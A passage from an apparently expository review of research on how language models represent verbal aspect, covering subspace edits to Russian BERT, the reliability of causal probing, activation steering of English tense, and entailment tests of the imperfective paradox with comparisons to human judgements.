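Pushing the model towards an unbounded reading had larger effects than pushing it towards a bounded one. The researchers suggest that this comes from their training data, because cue words for unbounded actions appear with imperfective verbs more consistently than cue words for bounded actions appear with perfective verbs.

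They also ran two controls. Edits in 20 random subspaces changed accuracy less and did not produce the same pattern, so the effect isn't just what happens when someone disturbs 20 dimensions of a hidden state. The boundedness edits also made no significant difference to whether the model predicted a singular or a plural verb, so they didn't wreck the hidden state in general. (The random edits may have been smaller than the real ones, because AlterRep scales each push by the component that is already there.)

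### What the Russian edit may have changed

The results are good evidence that BERT's choice of aspect depends on information in these 20 directions. Katinskaia and Yangarber conclude that this information is about whether the action is bounded, but the way they labelled their training examples makes that doubtful.

In their data, "He finished writing the letter" is labeled unbounded, although the letter is done, and "She forgot to charge the phone" is labeled bounded, although she never charged it. "Promise to" is also a bounded cue, although the promised action may never happen. Each label matches the aspect that the cue word normally requires of the verb after it, and doesn't reliably indicate how the event turned out. A subspace learned from such labels could therefore represent whether a cue word takes a perfective or an imperfective verb without representing whether events have limits.

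The classifiers could also have learned to recognise individual cue words. Apart from time nouns such as "year", each cue word appears with only one label, so identifying the word is enough to predict the label. The original AlterRep study avoided this problem because the same words appeared with both labels. Its classifiers had to distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

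However, the edit works at the verb's position, even though none of the training vectors came from there. If the 20 directions only distinguished "always" from "suddenly", shifting a hidden state along them would be unlikely to make the model favour imperfective verbs in a blank. The hidden state of "always" must have something in common with that of a blank that calls for an imperfective.

That shared element could be boundedness, but it could also be grammatical aspect. Some of the cue words are verbs with their own aspect, and ten of the thirteen "like" verbs on the list are imperfective. A direction that partly represented a word's own aspect would separate many of the training examples and also favour imperfective verbs at a blank.

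The strong effects in either-aspect contexts also seem to favour the researchers' reading. Almost none of these passages contain a listed cue word, so the edit can't simply be amplifying one already in the text. Katinskaia and Yangarber think the edit supplies the hint that the passage lacks. A simpler explanation for the size of the effect is that the model gives the two aspects similar probabilities in these contexts, so a small shift in either direction is enough to change its choice. In single-aspect contexts the model starts out more confident, and its accuracy is already too high to rise by 21 points.

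Tense is another possible confound. Russian perfective verbs have no present tense, so an edit that made present-tense verbs more likely would also favour the imperfective. This could distort the results of aspect inference, which counts verbs of any tense, and a check on grammatical number can't detect it. Iterative masking avoids the problem by comparing two forms of the same verb in the same tense. With that method, the edits still shifted accuracy by 2 to 18 points in the last layers, so tense can explain at most part of the effect.

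### Why the last layers matter

The largest changes came from edits after layer 20, and the imperfective gains of 21 and 10.3 points came from edits at layer 24, the last layer. BERT-base and RoBERTa-large also responded mostly to edits in their later layers. A last-layer edit at the blank can change which verb the model chooses, but not how it interprets the rest of the passage.

Editing a model's information about relative clauses had different effects. In "The skater the officers love is happy", a model has to match "is" with "skater", not "officers". Ravfogel and colleagues edited the hidden state at the blank for "is" so that it represented the blank as inside the relative clause. In BERT-base, this raised the probability of wrongly choosing "are" by up to 14 percentage points, but only edits in the middle layers (5 to 8 of 12) had the predicted effects. The later layers then apparently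 used the false information to pick the wrong noun. This is closer to the result one would hope for with event structure, where changing one fact should affect what the model infers from it.

BERT's middle layers may represent boundedness even though aspect edits there have weak effects. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that AlterRep uses linear classifiers on a non-linear network, so its failures are less informative than its successes. Directions learned from cue words may also not carry over to the blank until the last layers.

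In the Russian study, BERT-large did slightly better on single-aspect contexts when the researchers retrained only its last five layers to predict aspect than when they retrained all of them. Its F scores were about 88 for both aspects, compared with 86 for the perfective and 84 for the imperfective when all layers were retrained. This suggests that the earlier layers do much of the processing needed to predict aspect, since their output must already contain the information that the last five layers need. That information could still be either surface cues or event structure.

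### How much to trust an edited subspace

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that most of the effect of an edit of this kind may come from damage to other, correlated properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) take up this criticism in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. A classifier trained on one property can partly rely on another that tends to occur with it, so an edit along the classifier's direction changes both. For boundedness, one such property is whether the passage describes a habit, because habits tend to occur with words like "always".

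Using many directions may make this worse. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection, and changed the rest of the space less. Some of the 20 directions in the Russian study may therefore have little to do with boundedness.

Canby and colleagues measured the problem for a simpler property, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They edited BERT's hidden states with several methods and checked the results with new probes trained on separate sentences. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changes the intended property, and *selectivity* measures how well it preserves another property, here the number of a different noun near the verb. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else.) *Reliability* combines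 completeness *C* and selectivity *S*:

reliability = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

In the last layer, the scores were:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection (removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best non-linear edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Canby and colleagues use these results to answer the critics, whose evidence came from methods that remove a property. Methods that replace one value of a property with another did better, and the Russian study used one of those. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it creates hidden states that no sentence could produce. For example, nobody can write an English sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, but anyone can change "boy" to "boys".

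The same study found that AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12 of BERT's 12 layers, while non-linear edits did better in all the earlier ones. Perhaps the Russian edits worked best in late layers because AlterRep works best there. A more powerful method may do more unintended damage, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024).

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) applied AlterRep to the same kind of agreement data in the last layer of two models: Pythia-70M, which is very small, and Llama-3-8B, which is newer and larger than the models in the earlier test. AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 in Llama-3-8B and 0.49 in Pythia-70M. In Pythia-70M, the edit was almost perfectly complete, but its selectivity was only 0.32.

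Khorasani and colleagues also propose an edit that uses no probe. To make a subject "plural", they move the hidden state in whatever direction raises the score of "are" and lowers that of "is". In the last layer, one step of this edit is

*h* → *h* + α(*u*_are − *u*_is)

where *u* is the vector that the model compares with *h* to score a word. This edit was more reliable than AlterRep in both models, with scores of 0.87 and 0.89.

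That is a success for the method, but it also suggests a problem with interpreting last-layer edits. The edit is defined only by two output words, but according to the probes it changes the number of the subject and leaves most other properties unchanged. A high reliability score in the last layer therefore doesn't show whether an edit changed a property of the subject or just the word that the model was about to produce. The same problem applies to an edit that makes BERT choose *pisal* over *napisal*.

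In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a subtler way these experiments can mislead. Suppose that direction *a* varies with boundedness but no later layer uses it, while direction *b* affects the choice of verb but is normally the same for bounded and unbounded actions. The direction *w* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 separates bounded from unbounded examples because it contains *a*, and changing the activations along *w* changes the output because it contains *b*. Someone who tested only *w* would conclude that the model uses its representation of boundedness, although that information normally never reaches the output.

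This is most worrying when researchers search for directions that change the output, because directions that include *b* then score better. Katinskaia and Yangarber chose their directions by how well they separate the training examples, without looking at the output, which makes the problem less likely. A model could also spread one property over several directions, so a mixed direction isn't always a mistake. It would be useful to check whether the hidden states at the blank differ along the 20 directions between bounded and unbounded passages in unedited runs. The study doesn't report this.

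### Steering English verb forms

Klerings and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B while the models were writing. They already had a direction for each English verb pattern from the probing work, such as "progressive" or "perfect". Let *t* be the direction of the pattern they want and *s* that of the pattern the model would otherwise use, both with length 1. They tried three edits:

- adding the target: *h* + α*t*
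- adding the target and subtracting the source: *h* + α*t* − α*s*
- adding the target and removing the component along the source: *h* + α*t* − (*h·s*)*s*

They applied the edit in one layer, to the most recent token at each generation step. Qwen needed much larger values of α than Llama, apparently because its hidden states are larger in magnitude, so a small edit changes them relatively little.

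The models had three tasks: write any sentence, repeat a given sentence, and convert a sentence to a different tense or aspect after seeing examples. An output counted as a success if it had the target pattern, contained a verb, and didn't keep repeating itself.

| Task | Llama, tense | Llama, aspect | Qwen, tense | Qwen, aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sentence | 94% | 66% | 96% | 51% |

On the tasks with examples, the lowest success rate was 18%, for aspect in both models. On these tasks, the steering had to overcome a prompt that called for a different verb form. All of these figures are for the best combination of layer and steering strength found for each task and method, so they are probably optimistic.

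Some of the successful interventions changed only the aspect of the sentence. For example, steering Qwen towards the progressive turned "He has earned a six figure salary" into "He is earning a six figure salary". Subtracting the full source direction tended to make the results worse, but removing only the component along it mostly avoided this.

Other edits changed much more than the verb. Without steering, Llama wrote a sentence about the sun setting over the ocean. When steered towards the present tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old woman who had been a vegetarian for ten years. The researchers scored how similar in meaning the successful steered outputs were to the unsteered ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Across both tense and aspect, the average was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for conversion.

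Steering aspect often affected tense too, and steering tense often affected aspect. On average, fewer than half of the outputs had the target property, kept the other one unchanged and weren't degenerate. Although the directions for tense and aspect are nearly at right angles, the researchers couldn't control the two separately. The model's later layers can combine information from both directions, so steering along one may also affect the other property.

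Klerings and colleagues used their own probes to decide whether an output had the target pattern. This is only partly circular, because they fed the finished text back into the model without steering it and ran the probes on that, so the probes could not detect the steering itself. The probes could still misclassify the steered text, because the researchers trained them on sentences with a single verb. One of the steered sentences has several, describing the sun shining on a wedding, "casting" a glow, as a couple "exchanged" vows. A probe that adds up the whole sentence cannot identify which of these verbs should count.

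In a few examples, all about tense, the effect of steering depended on which tokens the researchers edited and for how long. Editing the token just before the verb changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing". Editing the first token of the verb was too late to change the tense, and longer edits tended to change the topic or produce nonsense. In the prompt, they had to edit all the tokens of the verb to have any effect. This pattern is expected if the edit influences the choice of the next word, such as "is" or "was". It doesn't rule out an effect on how the model represents the timing of the event, because such an effect would also matter most just before the verb.

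### Why a new verb form is not a new event

Steering a model towards the progressive, from "built a shed" to "was building a shed", might raise the probability of "was" and then of a verb in "-ing" without changing whatever the model represents about the shed. Similarly, someone can use find-and-replace to change every "built" in a document to "was building" without considering whether anything was finished.

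Asking the steered model about the shed afterwards wouldn't show whether the edit affected its answer directly or only by changing the words it wrote. Once the model has written "she was building a shed", it processes those words like any other text. If it then answers that the shed may be unfinished, it could have got this from its own new sentence.

Russian grammar requires the imperfective for "writing" in "he finished writing the letter". Editing the model's internal aspect information towards "bounded" could make it predict the perfective instead, which would be ungrammatical. The letter is finished either way, and a model that represented this correctly before the edit could still do so afterwards.

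The English directions have a similar limitation. There is no obvious reason why a direction that points towards the average progressive sentence would affect "she was running" and "she was building a shed" differently, but changing an event representation should have different consequences for the two.

An edit inside the model that marked the shed as finished, with the text unchanged, should make the model more likely to say that there is a shed to paint. After "she was running", a similar edit should not change the model's answer about whether she ran, because she ran either way. If an edit made the model more likely to answer "yes" to both questions, or to any question, it would be changing a direction for agreeing rather than for aspect.

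## Whether models draw the right conclusions from aspect

A model that represents event structure and uses it should infer from "she built a shed" that the shed was finished, but should not infer this from "she was building a shed". This is a stricter test than choosing a verb form, which a model can often do from a single cue word. A rule about verb endings alone can't pass it, because "she was running" implies that she ran, while "she was building a shed" doesn't imply that she built one. This difference is called the imperfective paradox.

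Other verb forms also affect what a reader can conclude. *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) gives the example "Elizabeth has gone to Meryton", which implies that she is there now, whereas "Elizabeth went to Meryton" implies only that she was there at some point. Tests of language models have mostly used the progressive, though.

### Seven small models and a gazebo

Ma and Miyao took 100 telic verbs, such as "build", and 100 atelic ones, such as "run". For each verb they wrote two premises in the past progressive, one of which then describes an interruption. In each of the resulting 400 items, the model must judge whether the simple past follows from the premise.

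| Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |
| The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| The athletes were running on the track, but hail began to fall. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |

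(In the full version of the second item, the storm comes before the roof is on.)

They tested seven open chat models from 2023 and 2024, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main prompt, they told the models to act as a strict logician and make no common-sense assumptions. The table shows how often each model answered "True".

| Model | Telic | Telic, interrupted | Atelic | Atelic, interrupted |
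|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct behaviour* | *0%* | *0%* | *100%* | *100%* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 55% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 50% | 100% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 46% | 100% | 92% |
| GLM-4-9B | 97% | 75% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 51% | 98% | 85% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98% | 57% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 100% | 47% | 100% | 88% |

On the items without an interruption, every model except Qwen2.5 behaved almost exactly as if it replaced any "was building" with "built" and any "was running" with "ran". That replacement gives the right answer for atelic verbs such as "run", so the near-perfect scores on those verbs mean little by themselves.

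The wording of the items encourages such a rule, because the conclusion repeats nearly every word of the premise. Ma and Miyao cite earlier research which found that models often accept a conclusion because of this kind of overlap. Asking "Is there a finished gazebo?" would have avoided the problem. The dataset also has no premises in the simple past, so it can't show whether these models infer completion from "built", which is the other half of the test.

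### What an interruption changes

The models correctly answered "False" to only 3% to 47% of the interrupted telic items. Ma and Miyao call this perhaps their most alarming finding and conclude that the expectation of a finished gazebo overrides the text's description of the storm.

However, the interruption lowered the share of "True" answers by 22 to 53 percentage points in the six models other than Qwen2.5. Much of the low accuracy comes from "Unknown" answers, which count as wrong. Gemma-2, for example, answered "True" to 50% of these items and "False" to 3%, so nearly all of the rest must have been "Unknown". That answer is defensible, because the prompt included an instruction to assume nothing, and a carpenter who loses a half-built gazebo to a storm may start again the following week.

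Interruptions had much less effect on the atelic items, where the same six models answered "True" only 2 to 13 points less often. This difference would be expected if the models distinguish events with endpoints, such as building, from events without them, such as running.

The interruptions differ, though. "Before the roof was on" practically means the gazebo was unfinished, while hail doesn't suggest that nobody ran. A model could get the difference from these clauses without using the verb's telicity. It would help to use the same interruption after both kinds of verb, such as hail, which can stop a carpenter as well as a runner.

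Qwen2.5 answered "Unknown" to the plain telic items far more often than any other model, but strangely, the interruptions didn't make it give that answer more often. Its "Unknown" answers about the gazebo were apparently not affected by evidence that the gazebo was unfinished.

### Four prompts

Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts:

- *Rule*: this states that the progressive doesn't imply completion for goal-oriented actions, but does imply that an activity occurred.
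- *Step by step*: the model first has to write down whether the action has a defined endpoint and whether it was completed.
- *Counterfactual*: the model first has to list three scenarios in which the action in the premise occurs but the result in the conclusion is not achieved.

For four of the models, the table gives accuracy on the plain telic items, followed by accuracy on the plain atelic ones.

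| Prompt | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-2 | DeepSeek-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict logician | 2% / 98% | 47% / 97% | 6% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Rule | 36% / 99% | 89% / 72% | 60% / 88% | 0% / 100% |
| Step by step | 67% / 65% | 97% / 37% | 98% / 15% | 40% / 94% |
| Counterfactual | 97% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 98% |

With the counterfactual prompt, most of the models switched from accepting nearly everything to doubting nearly everything. Ma and Miyao call this a "calibration crisis" and attribute it to the models' inability to adjust to the type of verb.

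The prompts are partly responsible for the errors. One asks for three scenarios in which the athletes were running but didn't run. No such scenarios exist, so a model that lists three has made a mistake before it gives its answer. The step-by-step prompt is also misleading, because "Was it completed?" is an odd question to ask about running.

The rule prompt is more informative. Ma and Miyao measure how differently a model treats the two kinds of verb by calculating

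gap = share of "True" for atelic verbs − share of "True" for telic verbs

on the items without interruptions. A model that treats all progressives alike has a gap of 0, and a perfect model has a gap of 1. Stating the rule raised the gap from 0.00 to 0.54 in Llama, from 0.06 to 0.48 in Gemma-2 and from 0.44 to 0.63 in Qwen2.5. It did almost nothing for Mistral and DeepSeek-LLM.

The rule comes with only four example verbs, so Llama must have sorted most of the other 196 by itself. It could therefore distinguish the two groups in some way that its answers to the first prompt didn't show. It may not have used telicity, because a model could apply the rule quite well by checking whether the verb has an object. Most of the telic verbs on the list normally take one ("knit", "repair", "devour"), and most of the atelic ones don't ("snore", "yawn", "wander").

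### Larger models do better

Ma and Miyao also gave the strict-logician prompt to five sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | "True" on plain telic items | "True" on plain atelic items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 7 billion | 53% | 97% | 0.44 |
| 14 billion | 61% | 98% | 0.37 |
| 32 billion | 9% | 92% | 0.83 |
| 72 billion | 16% | 97% | 0.81 |

They describe the relationship with size as monotonic, but the 14B model did worse than the 7B one, and the 72B model did slightly worse than the 32B one. Most of the improvement came between 14B and 32B. The 32B model answered 91% of the plain telic items correctly, so the high error rates above are not a general property of language models, even of models from 2024.

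The larger models did less well on the interrupted telic items, where the 32B model was right 53% of the time and the 72B model 43%. Some of those errors may again be defensible "Unknown" answers. The larger models were also given the same verbs, so they too could have relied on whether the verb has an object.

### Is the distinction encoded but overridden?

Ma and Miyao argue that the models' internal representations separate process from result, but that a strong expectation of success outweighs this distinction when the models answer. This is close to the idle-structure hypothesis, except that outweighed information can still have some effect on the answer.

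As evidence, they compared the vectors of each telic verb's progressive phrase ("was building") and simple past ("built"). They averaged the vectors for each form, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. They divided the verbs into four classes: creation ("build"), consumption ("eat"), change of state ("repair") and motion to a goal ("cross"). The median similarity was about 0.75 for creation verbs and 0.78 for motion verbs. Across the four classes, lower similarity was correlated with more false inferences of completion (*r* = −0.93, *p* = 0.07).

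The researchers reason that if the models' errors came from confusing the two verb forms, the classes with the most similar forms should produce the most errors. The opposite happened, so they infer that the errors arise later, when the models draw their conclusions.

The most serious problem is that the vectors come from BERT-base, not from any of the seven models that answered the questions. BERT-base is much older and smaller and was trained on a different task, so what it encodes is poor evidence about what Llama or Gemma-2 encodes.

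A correlation across four classes is also very fragile. Averaged over the seven models, the rate of false completion was 0.93 for change of state, 0.91 for consumption, 0.90 for creation and 0.84 for motion. Three of the four are nearly equal, so the correlation depends heavily on the motion class, which has only eight verbs. One motion verb is worth 12.5 points in each model's score. These averages also don't support Ma and Miyao's suggestion that bringing a new object into existence makes completion especially hard to doubt, at least on the plain items, because creation verbs produced slightly fewer errors than verbs of changing or consuming an object. (On the interrupted items, creation verbs did have the lowest accuracy, at 18%.)

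Even a reliable difference in similarity need not reflect event structure. "Was building" and "built" differ in an auxiliary and the form of the verb, but so do "was running" and "ran", and only in the second pair does the progressive imply the past. The comparison between classes covers only telic verbs, so it can't show whether BERT treats these two kinds of pair differently. Spelling may also affect similarity, since "crossing" and "crossed" share a stem, while several creation verbs, such as "write", "draw" and "weave", change theirs in the past tense. As in the similarity test of Li and colleagues, a cosine combines all these differences.

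To support the claim, researchers would have to find both the information and the errors in the same model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. They would need to train a probe to detect whether the text establishes that an event reached its endpoint, using sentences where neither the verb form nor the object reveals this. The most important test would use new verbs and items that Llama gets wrong. If the probe separated "was building a gazebo" from "built a gazebo" in this test, while treating "was running" and "ran" alike, the claim that Llama encodes the distinction would be much more plausible.

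Showing that something *overrides* the distinction requires more evidence. Ma and Miyao recorded only each model's final label, which can hide a difference in the probability of "True" between "built" and "was building". If Llama showed such a difference, the distinction would be affecting its output, but too weakly to change the label. Researchers could then strengthen the endpoint information inside the model, which should make Llama answer "Unknown" more often about the gazebo while still answering "True" when asked whether the athletes ran.

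### People depart from the textbook too

Ma and Miyao took their correct answers from semantic theory. They had three native speakers rate the sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity, but didn't ask them to judge the inferences. Other research suggests that people would have disagreed with many of the answers.

Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native English speakers whether sentences such as "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily mean that "I ate a strawberry" is also true. The participants answered on a slider from a certain "No" to a certain "Yes". They answered "Yes" for nearly all the atelic phrases, as theory predicts. Theory predicts "No" for all 30 telic phrases, but the answers leaned clearly that way for only four: "write a novel", "find a parking spot", "reach the summit" and "return home". Of the other 26,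 which included "build a house", the answers leaned towards "Yes" for 14 and were split for 12.

The researchers' explanation is that people consider how likely the action is to be left unfinished. People often stop reading a novel partway through, but they rarely stop eating a strawberry partway through. One participant described judging how likely the person was to complete the action. Another reported a method closer to the textbook account, in which some actions count as done only once they are complete.

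A follow-up tested that explanation by describing an interruption, as in "I was boiling an egg, but my camping stove ran out of fuel". Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, found that the interruption shifted people towards "No" for almost all achievements, but for only about half of the accomplishments. Answers for "write a novel" had little room to shift further. In other cases, people didn't think the endpoint was essential. When a sprained ankle kept the speaker from reaching the top, people still disagreed about whether the speaker had walked up a mountain, because some would count any decent hike on the way up.

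The only activity that shifted was "cook at home". Cooking as a pastime has no endpoint, but an interruption draws attention to the unfinished meal. *CoRE* (2025) has a similar example about sleep, which is normally an activity. If Sam's goal is a good night's sleep, "Sam was sleeping well" may not imply "Sam slept well". Ma and Miyao list "cook" as atelic, so at least one of their labels is doubtful for interrupted sentences.

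Going by these results, many people would answer "True" about a strawberry, so Ma and Miyao go too far in calling that answer a hallucination. It still counts somewhat against the seven small models, because they were prompted to use strict logic, while the people in these surveys could use their own judgement.

### GPT-4 and the unfinished book

Pruś and colleagues also gave their first set of questions to GPT-3.5. Like people, it showed no general tendency to answer "No" for telic phrases, but the phrases for which it favoured "No" were mostly different. There were seven, and people had leaned towards "No" for only two of them.

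GPT-4 did much better in the follow-up. Pruś and colleagues asked it each question 100 times at each of three temperatures (settings that control how random the output is) and counted how often it answered "Yes". When the action was interrupted, GPT-4 answered "Yes" less than 5% of the time for 19 of the 20 accomplishments and all eight achievements, and at least 98% of the time for nine of the ten activities. Its answers were closer to the textbook pattern than people's were. The comparison with Ma and Miyao's small models is not quite fair, because GPT-4 could only answer "Yes" or "No" and so couldn't be marked wrong for choosing "Unknown" over "False". But this doesn't explain the whole gap, since the small models accepted about half or more of the interrupted telic conclusions.

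The individual answers are harder to explain:

| Phrase | "Yes" without context | "Yes" after an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| build a house | 0% | 0% |
| draw a circle | 0% | 0% |
| write a note | 0% | 0% |
| eat a strawberry | 94% | 0% |
| boil a lobster | 79% | 0% |
| boil an egg | 25% | 0% |
| read a book | 0% | 85% |
| study history | 25% | 100% |

Without context, GPT-4's judgements only partly follow the likelihood of completion, as people's do. It accepted that the strawberry got eaten and not that the house got built, but it also rejected completion for drawing a circle and writing a note, which people nearly always finish. Drawing circles, building houses and writing letters are stock examples in the literature on the imperfective paradox, which is presumably in GPT-4's training data, so it may have recognised the puzzle. GPT-4 also inferred success much more often for boiling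 a lobster than for boiling an egg, for no obvious reason.

"Read a book" is the strangest result. GPT-4 rejected the inference when given no context, but mostly accepted it when told that the speaker had lost interest and left the last chapter unfinished. Learning that the reader didn't finish should not make it *more* likely that they read the book, even though someone could reasonably say they read a book after reading most of it, and people were divided about this sentence. A model that tracked whether the endpoint was reached, and answered on that basis, would not switch from rejecting the inference to accepting it.

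Pruś and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 differs from people because it lacks experience of the world. That might explain the egg and lobster examples, but it's a poor explanation for the interrupted sentences, where GPT-4 differed from people mainly in matching the theory more closely.

### Aspect in short stories

People don't usually encounter aspect in isolated sentences. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 16 short stories from research on human readers. Each story contains an accomplishment in one of two forms, such as "Lena ran down the stairs" or "Lena was running down the stairs". The models then judged a phrase about the result, either "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs", as "True", "False", "Both" or "Can't decide".

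The study covered GPT-4o and six open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used 30 variants of each prompt so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording. Unlike Ma and Miyao's dataset, it tests both halves of the inference:

| Verb form | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfective | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| perfective | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
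| imperfective | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| imperfective | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models matched people on perfective sentences but did much worse than people on imperfective ones. A model that always assumed the result had come about would score 100% in the first two rows and 0% in the others, and these models came fairly close to that pattern. The verb form still made some difference, since the models accepted "Lena downstairs" 88% of the time after the perfective and at most 65% of the time after the imperfective.

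The expected answers for the imperfective are debatable. By Ma and Miyao's standard, "Lena was running down the stairs" leaves open whether she reached the bottom, so "Can't decide" should be correct. But de Langis and colleagues expect "not downstairs" because she isn't there while she is still running. "Lena downstairs" has no tense, though, and nothing specifies which moment it describes. By the end of the story, several sentences later, she has probably arrived.

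If the models had been answering about the end of the story, they should have done better when the researchers removed the story and kept only the event. Some models improved and others got worse, but performance on the imperfective stayed low. People saw the same vague phrases and gave the expected answers much more often, so the gap between models and people needs some other explanation.

The stories also test a different consequence of aspect. In one, Rob does the dishes, Alisha waters the plants, and some time later there is a loud noise. People attribute the noise to the dishes more often if Rob "was washing" them than if he "washed" them, presumably because he could still have been washing them when it happened. The models also did so more often after "was washing", and the larger ones came closer to human rates. After "washed", all the models were less likely than people to attribute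 the noise to the dishes.

This result is more favorable to the used-structure hypothesis, since the question doesn't mention aspect or completion and the relevant verb is several sentences back. But models that did well on causes did not reliably do well on results. Llama-3.1-70B scored close to people when explaining the noise but not when judging whether events had reached their results. If one representation of the event guided both conclusions, scores on the two tasks should tend to be correlated, although seven models are too few to be sure whether they are.

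A simpler mechanism could also produce the effect. Stories usually report their main events in the simple past, so "was washing" stands out, and a model might pick the dishes because that sentence was unusual. In another of the study's tests, models filled in the missing letters of words, a task psychologists use to find out which words are on a person's mind. Right after the event, the models' choices roughly followed the human pattern. By the end of the story, they produced the event's key noun 33% less often on average, and the verb form made less difference. De Langis and colleagues suggest the models may be responding to the rarity of the verb form.

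### Fishing at the lake

In a 2007 experiment that recorded brain activity, readers reacted more strongly to an unlikely location than to a typical one after "The boy was fishing at the", but not after "The boy had fished at the". The usual explanation is that presenting an event as ongoing brings its setting to mind.

Cho, Chersoni and colleagues looked for the same pattern in BERT-base in *Modeling the Influence of Verb Aspect on the Activation of Typical Event Locations with BERT* (2021). They hid the last word and measured the surprisal of "lake" and of the less typical "swamp". Typical locations had lower surprisal, and people also find them less surprising, but the verb form made no detectable difference, either here or in a second dataset of 135 pairs of verbs and typical locations.

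An effect appeared only when the researchers stopped BERT from using any of the visible words outside the verb phrase. Locations then became somewhat less surprising after the progressive, though the evidence for this was weak in the larger dataset. Unlike the effect found in people, this one did not depend on whether the location was typical. BERT could have produced it by learning that phrases like "was fishing" often come before places, without representing the fishing any differently.

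This is weak evidence against event representations. The main dataset has only 32 items, and a model could represent that the fishing was still going on without becoming any more certain about the lake. Cho and colleagues present their results as preliminary. Their choice of consequence is still useful, because a model can't reproduce the human pattern by repeating a textbook rule about completion.

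### No event structure, or too much expectation?

The models may falsely infer "built" from "was building" because the words match, without representing whether the event reached its endpoint. Or they may represent this, but have stronger expectations about how things turn out. Ma and Miyao favour the second explanation and attribute these expectations to training text, where they suggest that writers tend to mention a goal when it matters to the outcome, and that the outcome is often success. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

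If expectations caused the errors, the models should make more of them about events that usually succeed. GPT-4's answers about strawberries and novels fit this, but its answers about circles and notes don't. The small models accepted nearly everything, which looks more like word matching. However, an acceptance rate of 98% for all verbs leaves little room for expectations to make a visible difference, so the result doesn't rule out their influence.

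Pure word matching is too simple an account of how these models handle aspect. If they only matched words, neither a stated rule nor an interruption should help them much more with telic verbs than with atelic ones. In several small models, both helped much more with telic verbs, and GPT-4 handled most interruptions almost perfectly. The distinction the models draw may still rest on objects or on the wording of the interruption.

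The two explanations are also less separate than they sound. An expectation that the carpenter will finish may involve some representation of gazebos and how people build them, or it may be only a high probability for the word "built". We can't determine which from the answers alone, and nobody has yet examined a model's internal states while it makes these errors.

All this evidence comes from models released between 2018 and 2024. There seem to be no published results on these inferences for the frontier models of 2026. The jump between the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 makes it risky to assume that newer models share the failures of the small ones. The newer models may well get nearly all of Ma and Miyao's items right, but they could do that by checking whether the verb has an object, and the items have been public long enough to be in training data.

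## What evidence would separate event structure from surface cues

Some researchers edited aspect inside Russian and English models and measured which verb forms the models produced. Others asked models whether the gazebo got built and measured the answers, without editing the hidden states. Separating event structure from surface cues requires both measurements in the same model. It also requires a standard for what counts as representing an event, because machine-learning papers often call any hidden state a "representation", which would settle the question by definition.

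### Three criteria for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, borrows a stricter standard from the philosophy of cognitive science. A model's hidden states represent a property of its input if they meet three criteria:

- *Information*: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform the task at hand.
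- *Misrepresentation*: a hidden state can get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and attaches a test to each. A successful probe is enough for information. To test for use, researchers edit a hidden state so that it carries less information about the property, then check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so the edit *a* has to make every plausible probe *g* less certain:

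H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

H is the entropy of the probe's predicted probabilities. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. No experiment can check every probe and property, so Harding suggests training several probes and controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations.

Removing information from a model also has to make its output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Removing information about number should bring both close to 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit would have changed the tense and left number alone. Similarly, removing information about completion should make the model's predictions uncertain about whether there is a shed after "she built a shed". If they became uncertain about who built it, the edit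 would have removed other information.

Misrepresenting something is different from having no information about it. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and that someone explains the error by saying BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would test this explanation by shifting the hidden state towards "noun" and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

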